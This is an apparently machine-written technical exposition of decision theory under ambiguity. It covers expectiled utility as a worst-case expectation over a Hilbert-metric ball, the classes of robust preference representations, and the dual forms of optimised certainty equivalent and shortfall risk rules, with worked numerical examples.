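$$\mathcal{H}(Q,P)=\log\frac{\sup\varphi}{\inf\varphi},\qquad v=\min\{\mathbb{E}^{Q}[U]:\ \mathcal{H}(Q,P)\le\log(1+\beta)\}.$$

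The largest and smallest values again exclude states with a total probability of zero. If an event has probability zero under only one of $Q$ and $P$, the distance between them is infinite.

An equivalent definition in Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, uses odds. A probability is in the ball exactly when it changes the relative odds of any two events by a factor of at most $1+\beta$. Cohen and Fausti also prove that the probabilities of a single event under $Q$ and $P$ never differ by more than $\tanh(\mathcal{H}/4)$. At the edge of the ball this limit is

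$$\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac14\log(1+\beta)\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{1+\beta}-1}{\sqrt{1+\beta}+1},$$

or about 17 percentage points for $\beta=1$ and 50 for $\beta=8$.

When $P$ has no atoms, meaning that one can split any event of positive probability into less likely parts, the reweightings are exactly the centre of the ball, which is $P$ itself, and the ball's extreme points (Delbaen 2013, *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*). An extreme point is a member that is not the average of two other members.

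Suppose a density equal to $a$ off $D$ and $(1+\beta)a$ on $D$ is the average of two densities $f$ and $g$ in the ball. If $f$ fell to $a-\varepsilon$ somewhere, it could be no higher than $(1+\beta)(a-\varepsilon)$ anywhere. Then $g$ would have to be at least $(1+\beta)(a+\varepsilon)$ on $D$ to keep the average there, and so at least $a+\varepsilon$ everywhere. But then the mean of $g$ would exceed one, which is impossible for a density. So neither $f$ nor $g$ falls below $a$. Since they average $a$ off $D$, both equal $a$ there. This caps both at $(1+\beta)a$ on $D$, and since their average there is also $(1+\beta)a$, both equal the original density.

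Suppose instead that a density between $a$ and $(1+\beta)a$ stays at least some fixed distance from both limits on an event of positive probability. We can split that event, or a part of it, into two equally likely halves. Raising the density slightly on one half and lowering it by the same amount on the other gives one new density, and swapping the halves gives another. The original density is the average of these two, so it is not an extreme point.

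Nature needs only one event because averaging reweightings never gives a lower expected utility than the worst of them. With four states, Cohen and Fausti's results imply that the ball is a solid with 14 corners, which are the reweightings for the events that contain at least one state but not all four. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result applies to closed convex sets, so choices identify the whole ball, not just its corners.

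### The same sets in statistics

Statisticians had been using these balls to find how far a Bayesian estimate could move if the right prior were a different one near the chosen prior. In 1992 Wasserman and Kadane developed simulation methods for finding the lowest and highest expectations over a density-ratio neighbourhood, the set of probabilities whose density relative to $P$ has a largest value at most $k$ times its smallest. This is the Hilbert ball when $k=1+\beta$. Bellini and colleagues appear to have been the first to notice that the lowest expectations are expectiles.

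Geweke and Petrella (1998), in *Prior Density-Ratio Class Robustness in Econometrics*, gave a fast method for computing such bounds exactly from simulated draws. In their econometric model, an established large-sample approximation was close to the exact bounds for some quantities but not for others. For equally weighted draws, the exact lower bound is the expectile of the draws, so the cut procedure also computes it.

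Wasserman had also studied how Bayesian updating affects these neighbourhoods. If the person learns that an event has occurred, the density of $Q$ relative to $P$ changes by the same factor in every state that remains possible. The ratio of its largest to its smallest value therefore cannot rise, so the updated $Q$ is still within the original distance of the updated $P$.

### What other distances would let Nature do

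Much of robust optimisation instead limits Nature with the Kullback-Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}^{Q}[\log\varphi]$ is the average log density under $Q$, while the Hilbert distance is the full range of the log density. The average can stay small even if the density is enormous on a rare event. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$, so it requires a distance between states. Often there is no natural one, for example between a light and a heavy weekly schedule.

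To compare the three on the act $X$, we set each limit to the smallest value that allows the reweighting of states 1 and 2 with $\beta=1$. For the Wasserstein distance, we place the states one unit apart on a line.

| Distance | Limit | Highest probability for a one-in-a-thousand event | Lowest expected utility of $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.057 | 2.5% | 4.42 |
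| Wasserstein | 1/3 | Depends on where the states lie | 4.125 |

The first two results are close for $X$ but differ widely for rare disasters. Under the Hilbert limit, Nature can at most double the odds of a one-in-a-thousand event, whereas the Kullback-Leibler limit lets it make the event 25 times as likely. A disappointment-averse person with a moderate $\beta$ therefore doesn't behave as if remote catastrophes were likely. The Kullback-Leibler limit here would also let Nature rule out any event with a probability of up to about 5.5%.

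Nature can move all the probability of state 3 to the neighbouring state 2 without reaching the Wasserstein limit. It could also move probability to states that have zero probability under $P$. Neither is possible in the Hilbert ball, where $Q$ and $P$ assign zero probability to exactly the same events.

The lower limit on the density matters as much as the upper one. Every density in the ball is at most $1+\beta$. If that were the only restriction, the better outcomes could get no weight, and the worst case would be the expected shortfall at level $1/(1+\beta)$, which is the average over the worst outcomes with that total probability. Delbaen uses this comparison to show that the expectile is never below the expected shortfall. For $X$ and $\beta=1$, the expected shortfall is the average of 0 and 3, or 1.5, while the expectile is 4.5.

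### From expected utility to the worst outcome, and negative β

At $\beta=0$ the ball contains only $P$, and the rule is expected utility. As $\beta$ tends to infinity, $Q_D$ approaches the ordinary conditional probability given $D$, so Nature can give any event of positive probability a probability close to 1. The value therefore falls towards the worst outcome or, more exactly, the essential infimum, which is the highest utility that the act is certain to reach or exceed. For $X$, the value is $24/(4+\beta)$ when $\beta>4$.

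If $\beta$ is negative, the minimum becomes a maximum. To see why, reverse the sign of all utilities. Gains become shortfalls, and the balance equation for $-U$ has the solution $-v$ with a factor of $1/(1+\beta)$ in place of $1+\beta$. This factor is above one, so the theorem applies to $-U$. Reversing the signs again gives

$$v=\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}^{Q}[U]:\ \mathcal{H}(Q,P)\le\log\frac{1}{1+\beta}\Big\}\qquad(-1<\beta\le 0).$$

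With $\beta=-1/2$, the value is the best-case expectation over the same ball as for $\beta=1$. The best case for $X$ doubles the odds of states 3 and 4, which gives a value of 7.5. The mean of 6 is halfway between this and the worst-case value of 4.5. For a statistician with $k=2$, 4.5 and 7.5 are the lower and upper bounds on the expectation of $X$.

### A different worst case for each act

The worst-case probability depends on the act, as it did with the two-member set $P$ and $Q$, so it can't be computed once and then used like an ordinary, more pessimistic prior. With $\beta=1$, the worst case raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 for $X$, but those of states 3 and 4 for its mirror image $Z$. Evaluating $Z$ with the probabilities for $X$ would give 7.5 instead of 4.5.

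An act's true value is the minimum over the ball, so any fixed member of the ball gives the act at least that value. Someone who reuses an old worst case for new acts will therefore tend to overvalue them and will never undervalue them.

Raising only an act's best outcome can change the worst-case probabilities. Suppose that the utility of $X$ in state 4 rises from 12 to 48. The old probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would give a value of 10.5. But the outcome of 9 in state 3 now disappoints as well, so the worst-case probabilities become 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the true value is 72/7, or about 10.29. A person choosing among many acts must therefore find the worst-case probabilities for each one, and can safely reuse them only for acts that disappoint in the same states.

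## Using a rule's properties to find its robust form

The proof that expectiled utility is a worst-case expectation started from a set of probabilities that someone had already found. For an unfamiliar rule we have no such set, but a few properties of the rule often tell us that one exists and how to compute it. Write the rule as $V(X)=I(U)$, where $U=u(X)$ lists the utility in each state and the functional $I$ turns that list into one number. Then check the following properties from the top down, and stop at the first failure:

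| Property of $I$ | Robust form once it holds | Class of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, continuous, normalised | None guaranteed | Rational |
| Quasi-concave | $\min_Q G(\mathbb{E}^Q[U],Q)$ | Uncertainty-averse |
| Constant-additive | $\min_Q\{\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+c(Q)\}$ | Variational |
| Positively homogeneous | $\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}^Q[U]$ | Maxmin expected utility |

### Where the procedure starts

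A functional is normalised if its value for a sure utility is that utility, and monotone if a higher utility in some state never lowers its value. In *Rational preferences under ambiguity*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues (2011) derive a normalised, monotone and continuous functional from four axioms. The first three are that preferences are complete and transitive, that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and that small changes in a mixture don't overturn a strict preference. Under the fourth, risk independence, mixing each of two sure outcomes with a third in the same proportion doesn't reverse their ranking. Sure outcomes in this framework are lotteries with known odds, so the person maximises expected utility when the odds are known.

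The three properties do not make a person cautious. Clara puts a weight of 0.6 on the lowest expectation over all probabilities and 0.4 on the highest, and her functional has all three properties. Her choices on a coin toss matched a worst-case rule, but with three states they do not. She values the utilities $(10,0,0)$ at 4, and $(0,10,0)$ also at 4. Averaging the two gives $(5,5,0)$, which she values at only 2. No worst-case rule can produce this drop, because the lowest expectation of an average is never below the average of the lowest expectations.

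The functional also depends on how we scale utility. If we replace $u$ by $\lambda u+\mu$, with $\lambda$ positive, the same preferences have the functional

$$I'(U)=\lambda\, I\!\left(\frac{U-\mu}{\lambda}\right)+\mu.$$

$I'$ and $I$ are identical for maxmin rules but can differ for rules higher in the table, so we must fix the zero and unit of utility before checking anything else.

### Adding a preference for hedging

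Quasi-concavity requires that a mixture is worth at least as much as the worse of its two ingredients:

$$I\big(aU+(1-a)V\big)\ \ge\ \min\{I(U),I(V)\}\qquad(0<a<1).$$

The matching axiom is uncertainty aversion, which Clara violates. Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, proved a representation theorem for the whole class. The value is a minimum over probabilities of a function $G$ of two things, the expected utility and the probability itself. We can compute $G$ from the rule:

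$$G(t,Q)=\sup\{I(V):\ \mathbb{E}^Q[V]\le t\}.$$

$G(t,Q)$ is the highest value an act can have if its expected utility under $Q$ is at most $t$. As Cerreia-Vioglio (2011) explains in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, $G$ lets a person treat some probabilities as more plausible than others. If $G(t,Q)$ is far above $t$, $Q$ rarely determines the minimum. For every $t$, at least one probability $Q$ has $G(t,Q)=t$, which ensures that sure utilities keep their value.

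A rule by Chateauneuf and Faro (2009) belongs to this class but not to the next. It gives each probability $Q$ a confidence $\varphi(Q)$ between 0 and 1, ignores probabilities below some threshold of confidence, and evaluates an act by the lowest value of $\mathbb{E}^Q[U]/\varphi(Q)$. Dividing by a low confidence raises the expectation, so a probability with low confidence is less likely to give the lowest value. This works only if utilities are never negative, so the worst outcome is assigned utility zero. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, show that other decreasing functions of confidence can replace $1/\varphi$ and yield the same class of preferences. Choices depend only on the resulting weights, so the confidence levels have no numerical meaning of their own.

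### Shifting and rescaling a bet

The last two properties concern how an act's value changes when we add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by a constant. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate both in their paper on rational preferences with a person who has linear utility. She finds 3 dollars for sure as good as a bet that pays 10 dollars if an uncertain event occurs and nothing otherwise. If her functional is constant-additive, she must assign a value of 1003 dollars to a bet that pays 1010 dollars if the event occurs and 1000 otherwise. If it is positively homogeneous, she must assign a value of 300 dollars to a bet that pays 1000 dollars if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. They argue that a reasonable person may reject either conclusion.

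The following four rules all value the original bet at 3 dollars:

| Rule | 10 or 0 | 1010 or 1000 | 1000 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, chance of the event at least 0.3 | 3 | 1003 | 300 |
| Expectiled utility, chance 1/2, $\beta=4/3$ | 3 | 1003 | 300 |
| Confidence-weighted, chance 0.5 (confidence 1) or 0.24 (confidence 0.8) | 3 | 1005 | 300 |
| Multiplier rule, chance 1/2, $\theta\approx5.55$ | 3 | 1003 | 3.85 |

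The confidence-weighted rule fails when we add 1000 dollars to the bet, because the bet's value rises by 1002 dollars, from 3 to 1005. For the original bet, the minimum is $2.4/0.8=3$, which comes from the probability 0.24. After the shift, that probability gives $1002.4/0.8=1253$, so the minimum is the ordinary expectation of 1005 under the other probability.

The multiplier rule comes from Hansen and Sargent's work on robust control in macroeconomics. Its value is

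$$I(U)=-\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-U/\theta}\big]=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+\theta R(Q\,\|\,P)\big\},$$

where $R$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, and a smaller $\theta$ means more caution. Adding a constant passes straight through this formula, but multiplying by 100 does not. As the stakes grow, a fixed penalty deters Nature less and less, so Nature can make the good outcome ever less likely. With a 50% chance of winning and this $\theta$, the bet is never worth more than $\theta\log 2$, or about 3.85 dollars, however large the prize. The rule is therefore variational but not maxmin. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised the general form with a penalty $c(Q)$, partly to give Hansen and Sargent's model a foundation in choice behaviour.

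Each property corresponds to an axiom about mixing acts with sure outcomes. Mixing $U$ with a sure utility $k$ gives $aU+(1-a)k$. Changing $k$ shifts this mixture, and changing $a$ also rescales it. Weak certainty independence, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014) state it in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, requires the ranking of two such mixtures to stay the same when $k$ changes and $a$ is fixed, which gives constant additivity. Full certainty independence requires the ranking to stay the same when both change, which adds positive homogeneity and leads to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. Chateauneuf and Faro keep independence only for mixtures with the worst outcome, which has utility zero, so these mixtures rescale acts without shifting them.

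### Why the minimum appears

The robust formulas come from a geometric fact about concave functions, namely that their graphs lie on or below the planes that touch them. Quasi-concavity alone doesn't make $I$ concave, but adding constant additivity does. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove this by raising the worse of two acts by a sure amount until both have the same value. If $I(U)$ exceeds $I(V)$ by $d$, then $V+d$ is exactly as good as $U$, and quasi-concavity gives

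$$I\big(\tfrac12U+\tfrac12V+\tfrac12d\big)\ge I(U).$$

Constant additivity lets us subtract $d/2$ from both sides, which leaves the average of $I(U)$ and $I(V)$ on the right. The same steps work for any other proportions.

Suppose now that there are finitely many states. At any act $U_0$, some plane touches the graph of $I$ and lies nowhere below it, so there are slopes $q_s$ with

$$I(U)\le I(U_0)+\sum_s q_s\,\big(U(s)-U_0(s)\big)\qquad\text{for all }U.$$

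Raise the utility of $U_0$ by 1 in state $s$ alone. By monotonicity the left side is at least $I(U_0)$, so $q_s$ cannot be negative. Next, raise or lower the utility by 1 in every state. The left side changes by exactly 1 in the same direction, which is compatible with the inequality in both directions only if the slopes sum to one. The slopes are therefore a probability $Q$. For every $Q$, the lowest plane with these slopes that stays above the graph has height

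$$c(Q)=\sup_U\big\{I(U)-\mathbb{E}^Q[U]\big\}$$

at the origin. So $I(U)\le\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+c(Q)$ for every $Q$, with equality for the plane that touches the graph at $U$. This is the variational formula.

If $I$ is also positively homogeneous, multiplying $U$ by a large number multiplies the difference $I(U)-\mathbb{E}^Q[U]$ by the same number. The penalty must then be zero or infinite. The probabilities with zero penalty form the maxmin set:

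$$\mathcal{C}=\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}^Q[U]\ge I(U)\text{ for all }U\}.$$

A single act can show that a probability is outside this set. For the person with $\beta=1$, the act $X$ from the four-state example is worth 4.5, but its expected utility under the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is 3.9. The penalty for these probabilities is therefore at least 0.6, and scaling $X$ up raises this lower bound without limit, so the penalty is infinite. This agrees with the Hilbert ball, where the largest density value can be at most twice the smallest, because here it is four times the smallest.

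Without constant additivity, the slopes need not sum to one. In the confidence-weighted example, the plane for the probability 0.24 has slopes of 0.3 and 0.95, which sum to 1.25. If the rule is only quasi-concave, we can still separate $U$ from the convex set of acts strictly better than it. Only the direction of the separating plane matters, so we can rescale its slopes to sum to one, which makes them a probability. $G$ is then the best value available on or below the plane.

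Choices determine the penalty uniquely if utility is unbounded. If utility is bounded, we cannot scale acts up without limit, so the formula for $c(Q)$ gives a finite number even for a maxmin rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' paper on variational preferences shows that there is then a smallest and a largest penalty, and that any convex, lower semicontinuous function between them represents the same choices. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and someone maximises expected utility, treating a coin as fair. The smallest penalty for a chance $q$ of heads is $|q-\tfrac12|$, while the largest is infinite for every $q$ except 1/2. A probability can therefore have a finite penalty even if the person doesn't take it seriously.

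### Midpoints from bets

All these axioms mix acts state by state, and it isn't obvious how to mix outcomes such as an exhilarating climb and a tolerable run. Treating outcomes as lotteries solves this, since one can always toss a coin between two outcomes, but it works poorly for disappointment aversion. In the common-ratio paradox, the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. The reversal that Gul's theory allows therefore violates risk independence, one of the procedure's starting axioms.

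Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, construct mixtures from bets instead. Their construction applies to biseparable preferences, which evaluate a bet that yields $x$ if $E$ occurs and a worse outcome $y$ otherwise by

$$\rho(E)\,u(x)+(1-\rho(E))\,u(y).$$

The weight $\rho(E)$ depends on the event but not on the stakes. For expectiled utility it is $P(E)/(1+\beta(1-P(E)))$. Take any event with a weight strictly between 0 and 1. An outcome $z$ that is no better than $x$ and no worse than $y$ is their preference midpoint if the person is indifferent between two bets on this event:

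1. The simple bet yields $x$ if $E$ occurs and $y$ otherwise.
2. The compound bet yields the certainty equivalent of "$x$ if $E$, otherwise $z$" if $E$ occurs, and the certainty equivalent of "$z$ if $E$, otherwise $y$" if it doesn't.

Writing $\rho$ for $\rho(E)$, the compound bet is worth

$$\rho^2u(x)+2\rho(1-\rho)\,u(z)+(1-\rho)^2u(y).$$

Setting this equal to the value of the simple bet and cancelling $\rho(1-\rho)$ gives $u(z)=\tfrac12u(x)+\tfrac12u(y)$, so an experimenter can find the midpoint without knowing the utility function or the weight.

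Suppose a person has square-root utility and puts a weight of 0.4 on the better side of a coin toss. Her midpoint between 100 euros and nothing is 25 euros, because its utility of 5 is halfway between 10 and 0. She values a toss for 100 or 25 euros at 49 euros, and a toss for 25 euros or nothing at 4 euros. A toss for 49 or 4 euros is worth 16 euros to her, the same as a toss for 100 euros or nothing. If the experimenter tried 36 euros instead of 25, the toss between the two resulting values would be worth about 20 euros to her, which is more than 16, so the guess would be too high.

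The requirement that $z$ lies between $x$ and $y$ is necessary. Ghirardato and colleagues give an example in which $x$ and $y$ are both 1 but an outcome of 2 satisfies the indifference, because the person gives one of the two states no weight when that state has the better outcome. Repeated halving gives mixtures in other proportions, such as three quarters to one quarter, and continuity gives the remaining proportions.

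A preference is invariant biseparable if, for some continuous utility function, its functional is monotone, constant-additive and positively homogeneous. The three properties hold together from the start, so the only question left is whether there is a minimum. The axiom that adds it is ambiguity hedging, which Bellini and colleagues state as follows, with $\oplus$ for mixtures built from midpoints:

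$$X\sim Y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tfrac12X\oplus\tfrac12Y\succsim X.$$

For the person with $\beta=1$, the act $X$ and its mirror image $Z$ are each worth 4.5, and an equal mix of the two is worth 6. Ambiguity hedging allows every maxmin rule, so expectiled utility requires a stronger axiom, disappointment hedging.

Some invariant biseparable preferences violate ambiguity hedging even though they have a reference probability. Bellini and colleagues mention the $L^p$-quantiles, which balance gains and shortfalls after raising each of them to the power $p-1$. The case $p=2$ gives expectiles. With $p=3$ and equal weights on the two sides, the rule balances squared gains against squared shortfalls. If three states are equally likely, it values $(10,0,0)$ and $(0,10,0)$ at 4.14 each and their average, $(5,5,0)$, at 2.93. It values $(10,10,0)$ and $(10,0,10)$ at 5.86 each and their average, $(10,5,5)$,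 at 7.07. Mixing lowers the value in the first case and raises it in the second, so this rule is neither a minimum nor a maximum of expected utilities.

### When one minimum is not enough

Without concavity, an invariant biseparable functional is a maximum of minima. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues established this in 2022 in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*. In their interpretation, an optimistic self chooses a set of probabilities and a pessimistic self then chooses the worst member of it:

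$$I(U)=\max_{\mathcal{C}\in\mathbb{C}}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}^Q[U].$$

Here $\mathbb{C}$ is a collection of sets. Clara's rule has one set for each state, containing all probabilities that give that state at least 0.4. The optimist picks the state with the highest utility, and the pessimist puts the remaining 0.6 on the state with the lowest. For $(5,5,0)$ this gives $0.4\cdot5=2$, as before.

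With finitely many states, we can construct suitable sets for any such rule. For each $W$ with $I(W)=0$, let $\mathcal{C}_W$ be the set of probabilities under which $W$ has an expected utility of at least zero. If $W=U-I(U)$, every probability in $\mathcal{C}_W$ gives $U$ an expectation of at least $I(U)$, so the maximum over $W$ of the minimum expectation of $U$ is at least $I(U)$. It is also no higher. For any other $W$, let $m$ be the minimum expectation of $U$ over $\mathcal{C}_W$. By the duality theorem of linear programming, $U\ge m+\lambda W$ in every state for some $\lambda\ge0$. By constant additivity and positive homogeneity, $I(m+\lambda W)=m$, so monotonicity gives $I(U)\ge m$.

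In 2022, Castagnoli and co-authors proved a related result for star-shaped risk measures. In terms of gains, these are constant-additive rules under which a fraction of an act is worth at least that fraction of the act's value. Every such rule is a maximum of variational values, so penalties appear inside the maximum. The same argument works if we restrict $\lambda$ to numbers between 0 and 1.

Another representation keeps one set of probabilities but gives weight to its best case as well as its worst. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that every rational preference has such a form, but the weight may vary from act to act. The set is determined by the rankings that hold however both acts are mixed with a third. With three states, Clara's set contains the probabilities that give no state more than 0.6. Expectations of $(10,0,0)$ over this set range from 0 to 6, so her value of 4 implies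 a weight of 1/3 on the minimum. For $(10,10,0)$ the range is 4 to 10, so the same value implies that all the weight is on the minimum. Her original formula had a constant weight of 0.6 and a larger set. Her choices therefore fit two quite different accounts of her doubts (the set) and her caution (the weight). *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) proposes a way to identify both uniquely, in a model that adds such a mixing weight to uncertainty-averse preferences.

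### Sorting rules, and how the sorting goes wrong

All the rules below are monotone, continuous and normalised:

| Rule | Quasi-concave | Constant-additive | Positively homogeneous | Robust form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | A single probability |
| Expectiled utility, $\beta>0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimum over a set |
| Expected shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimum over a set |
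| Multiplier rule | Yes | Yes | No | Minimum with a penalty |
| Confidence-weighted rule | Yes | No | Yes | Minimum of $G$ |
| Expectiled utility, $\beta<0$ | No | Yes | Yes | Maximum over a set |
| Clara's rule, three or more states | No | Yes | Yes | Maximum of minima |
| $L^p$-quantiles, $p\ne2$ | No | Yes | Yes | Maximum of minima |

The easiest mistake is to check the properties in money when they hold only in utility. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility values a fair toss for 0 or 100 euros at 25 euros. If we add 100 euros to both outcomes, she values the toss at about 146 euros, not the 125 that constant additivity requires. Her rule therefore appears to violate constant additivity in euros, although it satisfies it in utility, where the rule is a plain average.

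The choice of utility can even change which class a preference is assigned to. With linear utility and one reference probability, the multiplier rule gives every monetary act the same certainty equivalent as expected utility with $u(x)=-e^{-x/\theta}$. Choices between bets on money therefore can't distinguish the two, and the midpoint construction would recover the exponential utility and classify the person as an expected-utility maximiser. Acts whose outcomes are lotteries can distinguish them, because the multiplier rule averages utilities over the known odds within each state and adjusts for uncertainty about the probabilities only across states. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* shows how to measure the rule's parameters from observable choices.

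Quasi-concavity concerns mixtures of acts, which are state-by-state averages. A mixture also differs from a coin toss between the acts. If the person with $\beta=1$ tosses an independent coin to decide between $X$ and $Z$, she faces the same lottery as with $X$ or $Z$ alone, so the value stays at 4.5.

Bets alone do not determine the worst-case set. Every $Q$ in the set must satisfy $\mathbb{E}^Q[U]\ge I(U)$ for all acts, and bets have only two outcomes. With $\beta=1$ and four equally likely states, the probabilities 2/5, 4/15, 4/21 and 1/7 give every event $E$ at least the weight $\rho(E)$ that the person uses for bets. But under these probabilities $X$ has an expected utility of about 4.23, less than its value of 4.5. A set built from bets alone would include them and make the rule too cautious.

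Finally, a rule can be concave and constant-additive and still fail monotonicity. One example is the mean of utility minus a tenth of its variance. It values a fair toss for 0 or 30 at $15-22.5=-7.5$, less than the value of 0 for sure, even though the toss never yields less than 0. The tangent plane at this act has slopes of 2 and $-1$. These sum to one, as constant additivity requires, but they cannot be probabilities because one is negative, so the rule has no worst-case form over all acts.

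## Deriving the robust form of a rule defined by a loss function

The penalty formula $c(Q)=\sup_U\{I(U)-\mathbb{E}^Q[U]\}$ covers every concave, constant-additive rule, but it requires a search over all acts for each probability $Q$. We can skip that search for two families of rules, because each rule in them comes from a single function of one number. Ben-Tal and Teboulle proposed the first family, the optimised certainty equivalents, in 1986, and used duality to link it to penalties on probabilities in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007). The second family, which we call zero-level rules, goes back to Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*. In finance, its members are known as shortfall risk measures.

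Both families use only expectations under $P$, so they are law-invariant, meaning acts with the same distribution have the same value. Expected shortfall belongs to the first family and the expectile to the second. The multiplier rule, which the finance literature calls the entropic rule, belongs to both.

### Splitting an act into a sure part and a remainder

For gains, as Arai, Asano and Nishide (2017), in *Optimal Initial Capital Induced by the Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, write it, the optimised certainty equivalent of an act with utilities $U$ is

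$$S_g(U)=\sup_{\eta}\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[g(U-\eta)]\big\}.$$

The person takes a sure amount $\eta$ now, which counts in full, and leaves the remainder $U-\eta$ to chance. She values the remainder with a concave, nondecreasing function $g$ that satisfies $g(0)=0$ and $g(x)\le x$. A negative remainder therefore counts for at least its size, and a positive one for at most its size. A larger $\eta$ gives her more for certain but lowers the remainder, and the rule chooses the $\eta$ that best balances the two.

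To find the robust form, define the convex conjugate of $g$, with the signs arranged for gains, as

$$g^*(y)=\sup_x\{g(x)-xy\}.$$

By this definition $g(x)\le xy+g^*(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Take any probability $Q$ with density $\varphi=dQ/dP$. In each state, put $x=U-\eta$ and $y=\varphi$, and then average under $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(U-\eta)]\le\mathbb{E}^Q[U]-\eta+\mathbb{E}[g^*(\varphi)].$$

Moving $\eta$ to the left side gives an inequality whose left side doesn't depend on $Q$ and whose right side doesn't depend on $\eta$. The inequality holds for every $\eta$ and $Q$, so $S_g(U)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+\mathbb{E}[g^*(\varphi)]$ for every $Q$.

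One probability turns this into an equality. If $g$ is smooth, the best $\eta$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[g'(U-\eta)]=1$, because at that point one more unit taken now costs exactly one unit of expected $g$. The numbers $g'(U-\eta)$ are never negative and average one, so they are the density of a probability. The inequality $g(x)\le xy+g^*(y)$ holds with equality when $y=g'(x)$. Therefore

$$S_g(U)=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+\mathbb{E}[g^*(dQ/dP)]\big\},$$

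and the worst-case density in each state is the slope of $g$ at the remainder. If $g$ has a kink, the density there can lie anywhere between the slopes on its two sides, as Drapeau, Kupper and Papapantoleon (2012), in *A Fourier Approach to the Computation of CV@R and Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove. The penalty is a divergence: it is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=P$.

### What different functions give

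With the exponential function $g(x)=(1-e^{-\gamma x})/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is positive, the condition for $\eta$ becomes $e^{\gamma\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma U}]=1$. At its solution the expected value of $g$ is zero, so the whole value comes from the sure part:

$$S_g(U)=\eta=-\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma U}].$$

The conjugate is $g^*(y)=(y\log y-y+1)/\gamma$. Since a density has mean one, the last two terms cancel in the expectation, leaving $1/\gamma$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the multiplier rule with $\theta=1/\gamma$. For the act $X$, with utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12, and $\gamma=0.25$, the rule gives about 3.60.

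A function with one kink and two straight pieces gives a set of probabilities instead of a graded penalty. Let $g$ have slope $a$ for gains and slope $b$ for shortfalls, with $0\le a<1<b$. Then $g^*(y)$ is zero if $y$ lies between $a$ and $b$ and infinite otherwise, so Nature may choose any density between these two bounds at no cost. It assigns the density $b$ to the worst outcomes and $a$ to the rest. For the density to average one, the worst outcomes must have total probability

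$$p=\frac{1-a}{b-a}.$$

The value is then $a$ times the mean plus $1-a$ times the expected shortfall at level $p$. With $a=0$ and $b=2$, the value is just the expected shortfall at level 1/2, which is 1.5 for $X$. With $a=2/3$ and $b=4/3$, the level is again 1/2 and the value for $X$ is $\tfrac23\cdot6+\tfrac13\cdot1.5=4.5$. The expectile with $\beta=1$ has the same value for $X$, but the two rules give different values for some other acts.

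The mean-variance rule, which valued a fair toss for 0 or 30 at $-7.5$, can be repaired by changing its quadratic function. If $g(x)=x-x^2/10$ for every $x$, the best $\eta$ is the mean and the value is the mean minus a tenth of the variance. But $g$ decreases beyond $x=5$, so larger gains can lower the value. Keeping $g$ at its peak of 2.5 for all larger $x$ makes the rule monotone. Drapeau and colleagues list this monotone mean-variance rule among the optimised certainty equivalents. The toss is now worth 2.5. In its worst case, Nature makes the bad outcome certain, which lowers the expectation to 0 but adds a penalty of 2.5.

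The following table shows what each rule does with $X$:

| Rule | Worst-case probabilities of states 1 to 4 | Expected utility | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Densities between 2/3 and 4/3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.167, 0.167 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Monotone mean-variance | 0.533, 0.383, 0.083, 0 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.78 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=0.25$ | 0.614, 0.290, 0.065, 0.031 | 1.82 | 1.78 | 3.60 |
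| Expected shortfall at 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The order of the values depends on the coefficients. For example, with $\gamma=1$ the entropic rule values $X$ at about 1.34, which is less than the expected shortfall of $X$. The worst-case probabilities alone don't measure how cautious a rule is. The entropic rule's probabilities look nearly as pessimistic as those of expected shortfall, but the penalty makes up almost half of the entropic value.

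### Zero-level rules and the free scale

A zero-level rule asks how much one could take away from an act before it stops being acceptable:

$$Z_\ell(U)=\max\big\{m:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]\ge0\big\}.$$

The function $\ell$ is concave and nondecreasing, with $\ell(0)=0$ and $\ell(x)>0$ for gains. The expectile is the case where $\ell(x)=x$ for gains and $\ell(x)=(1+\beta)x$ for shortfalls. The largest $m$ that meets the condition is then the solution of the balance equation.

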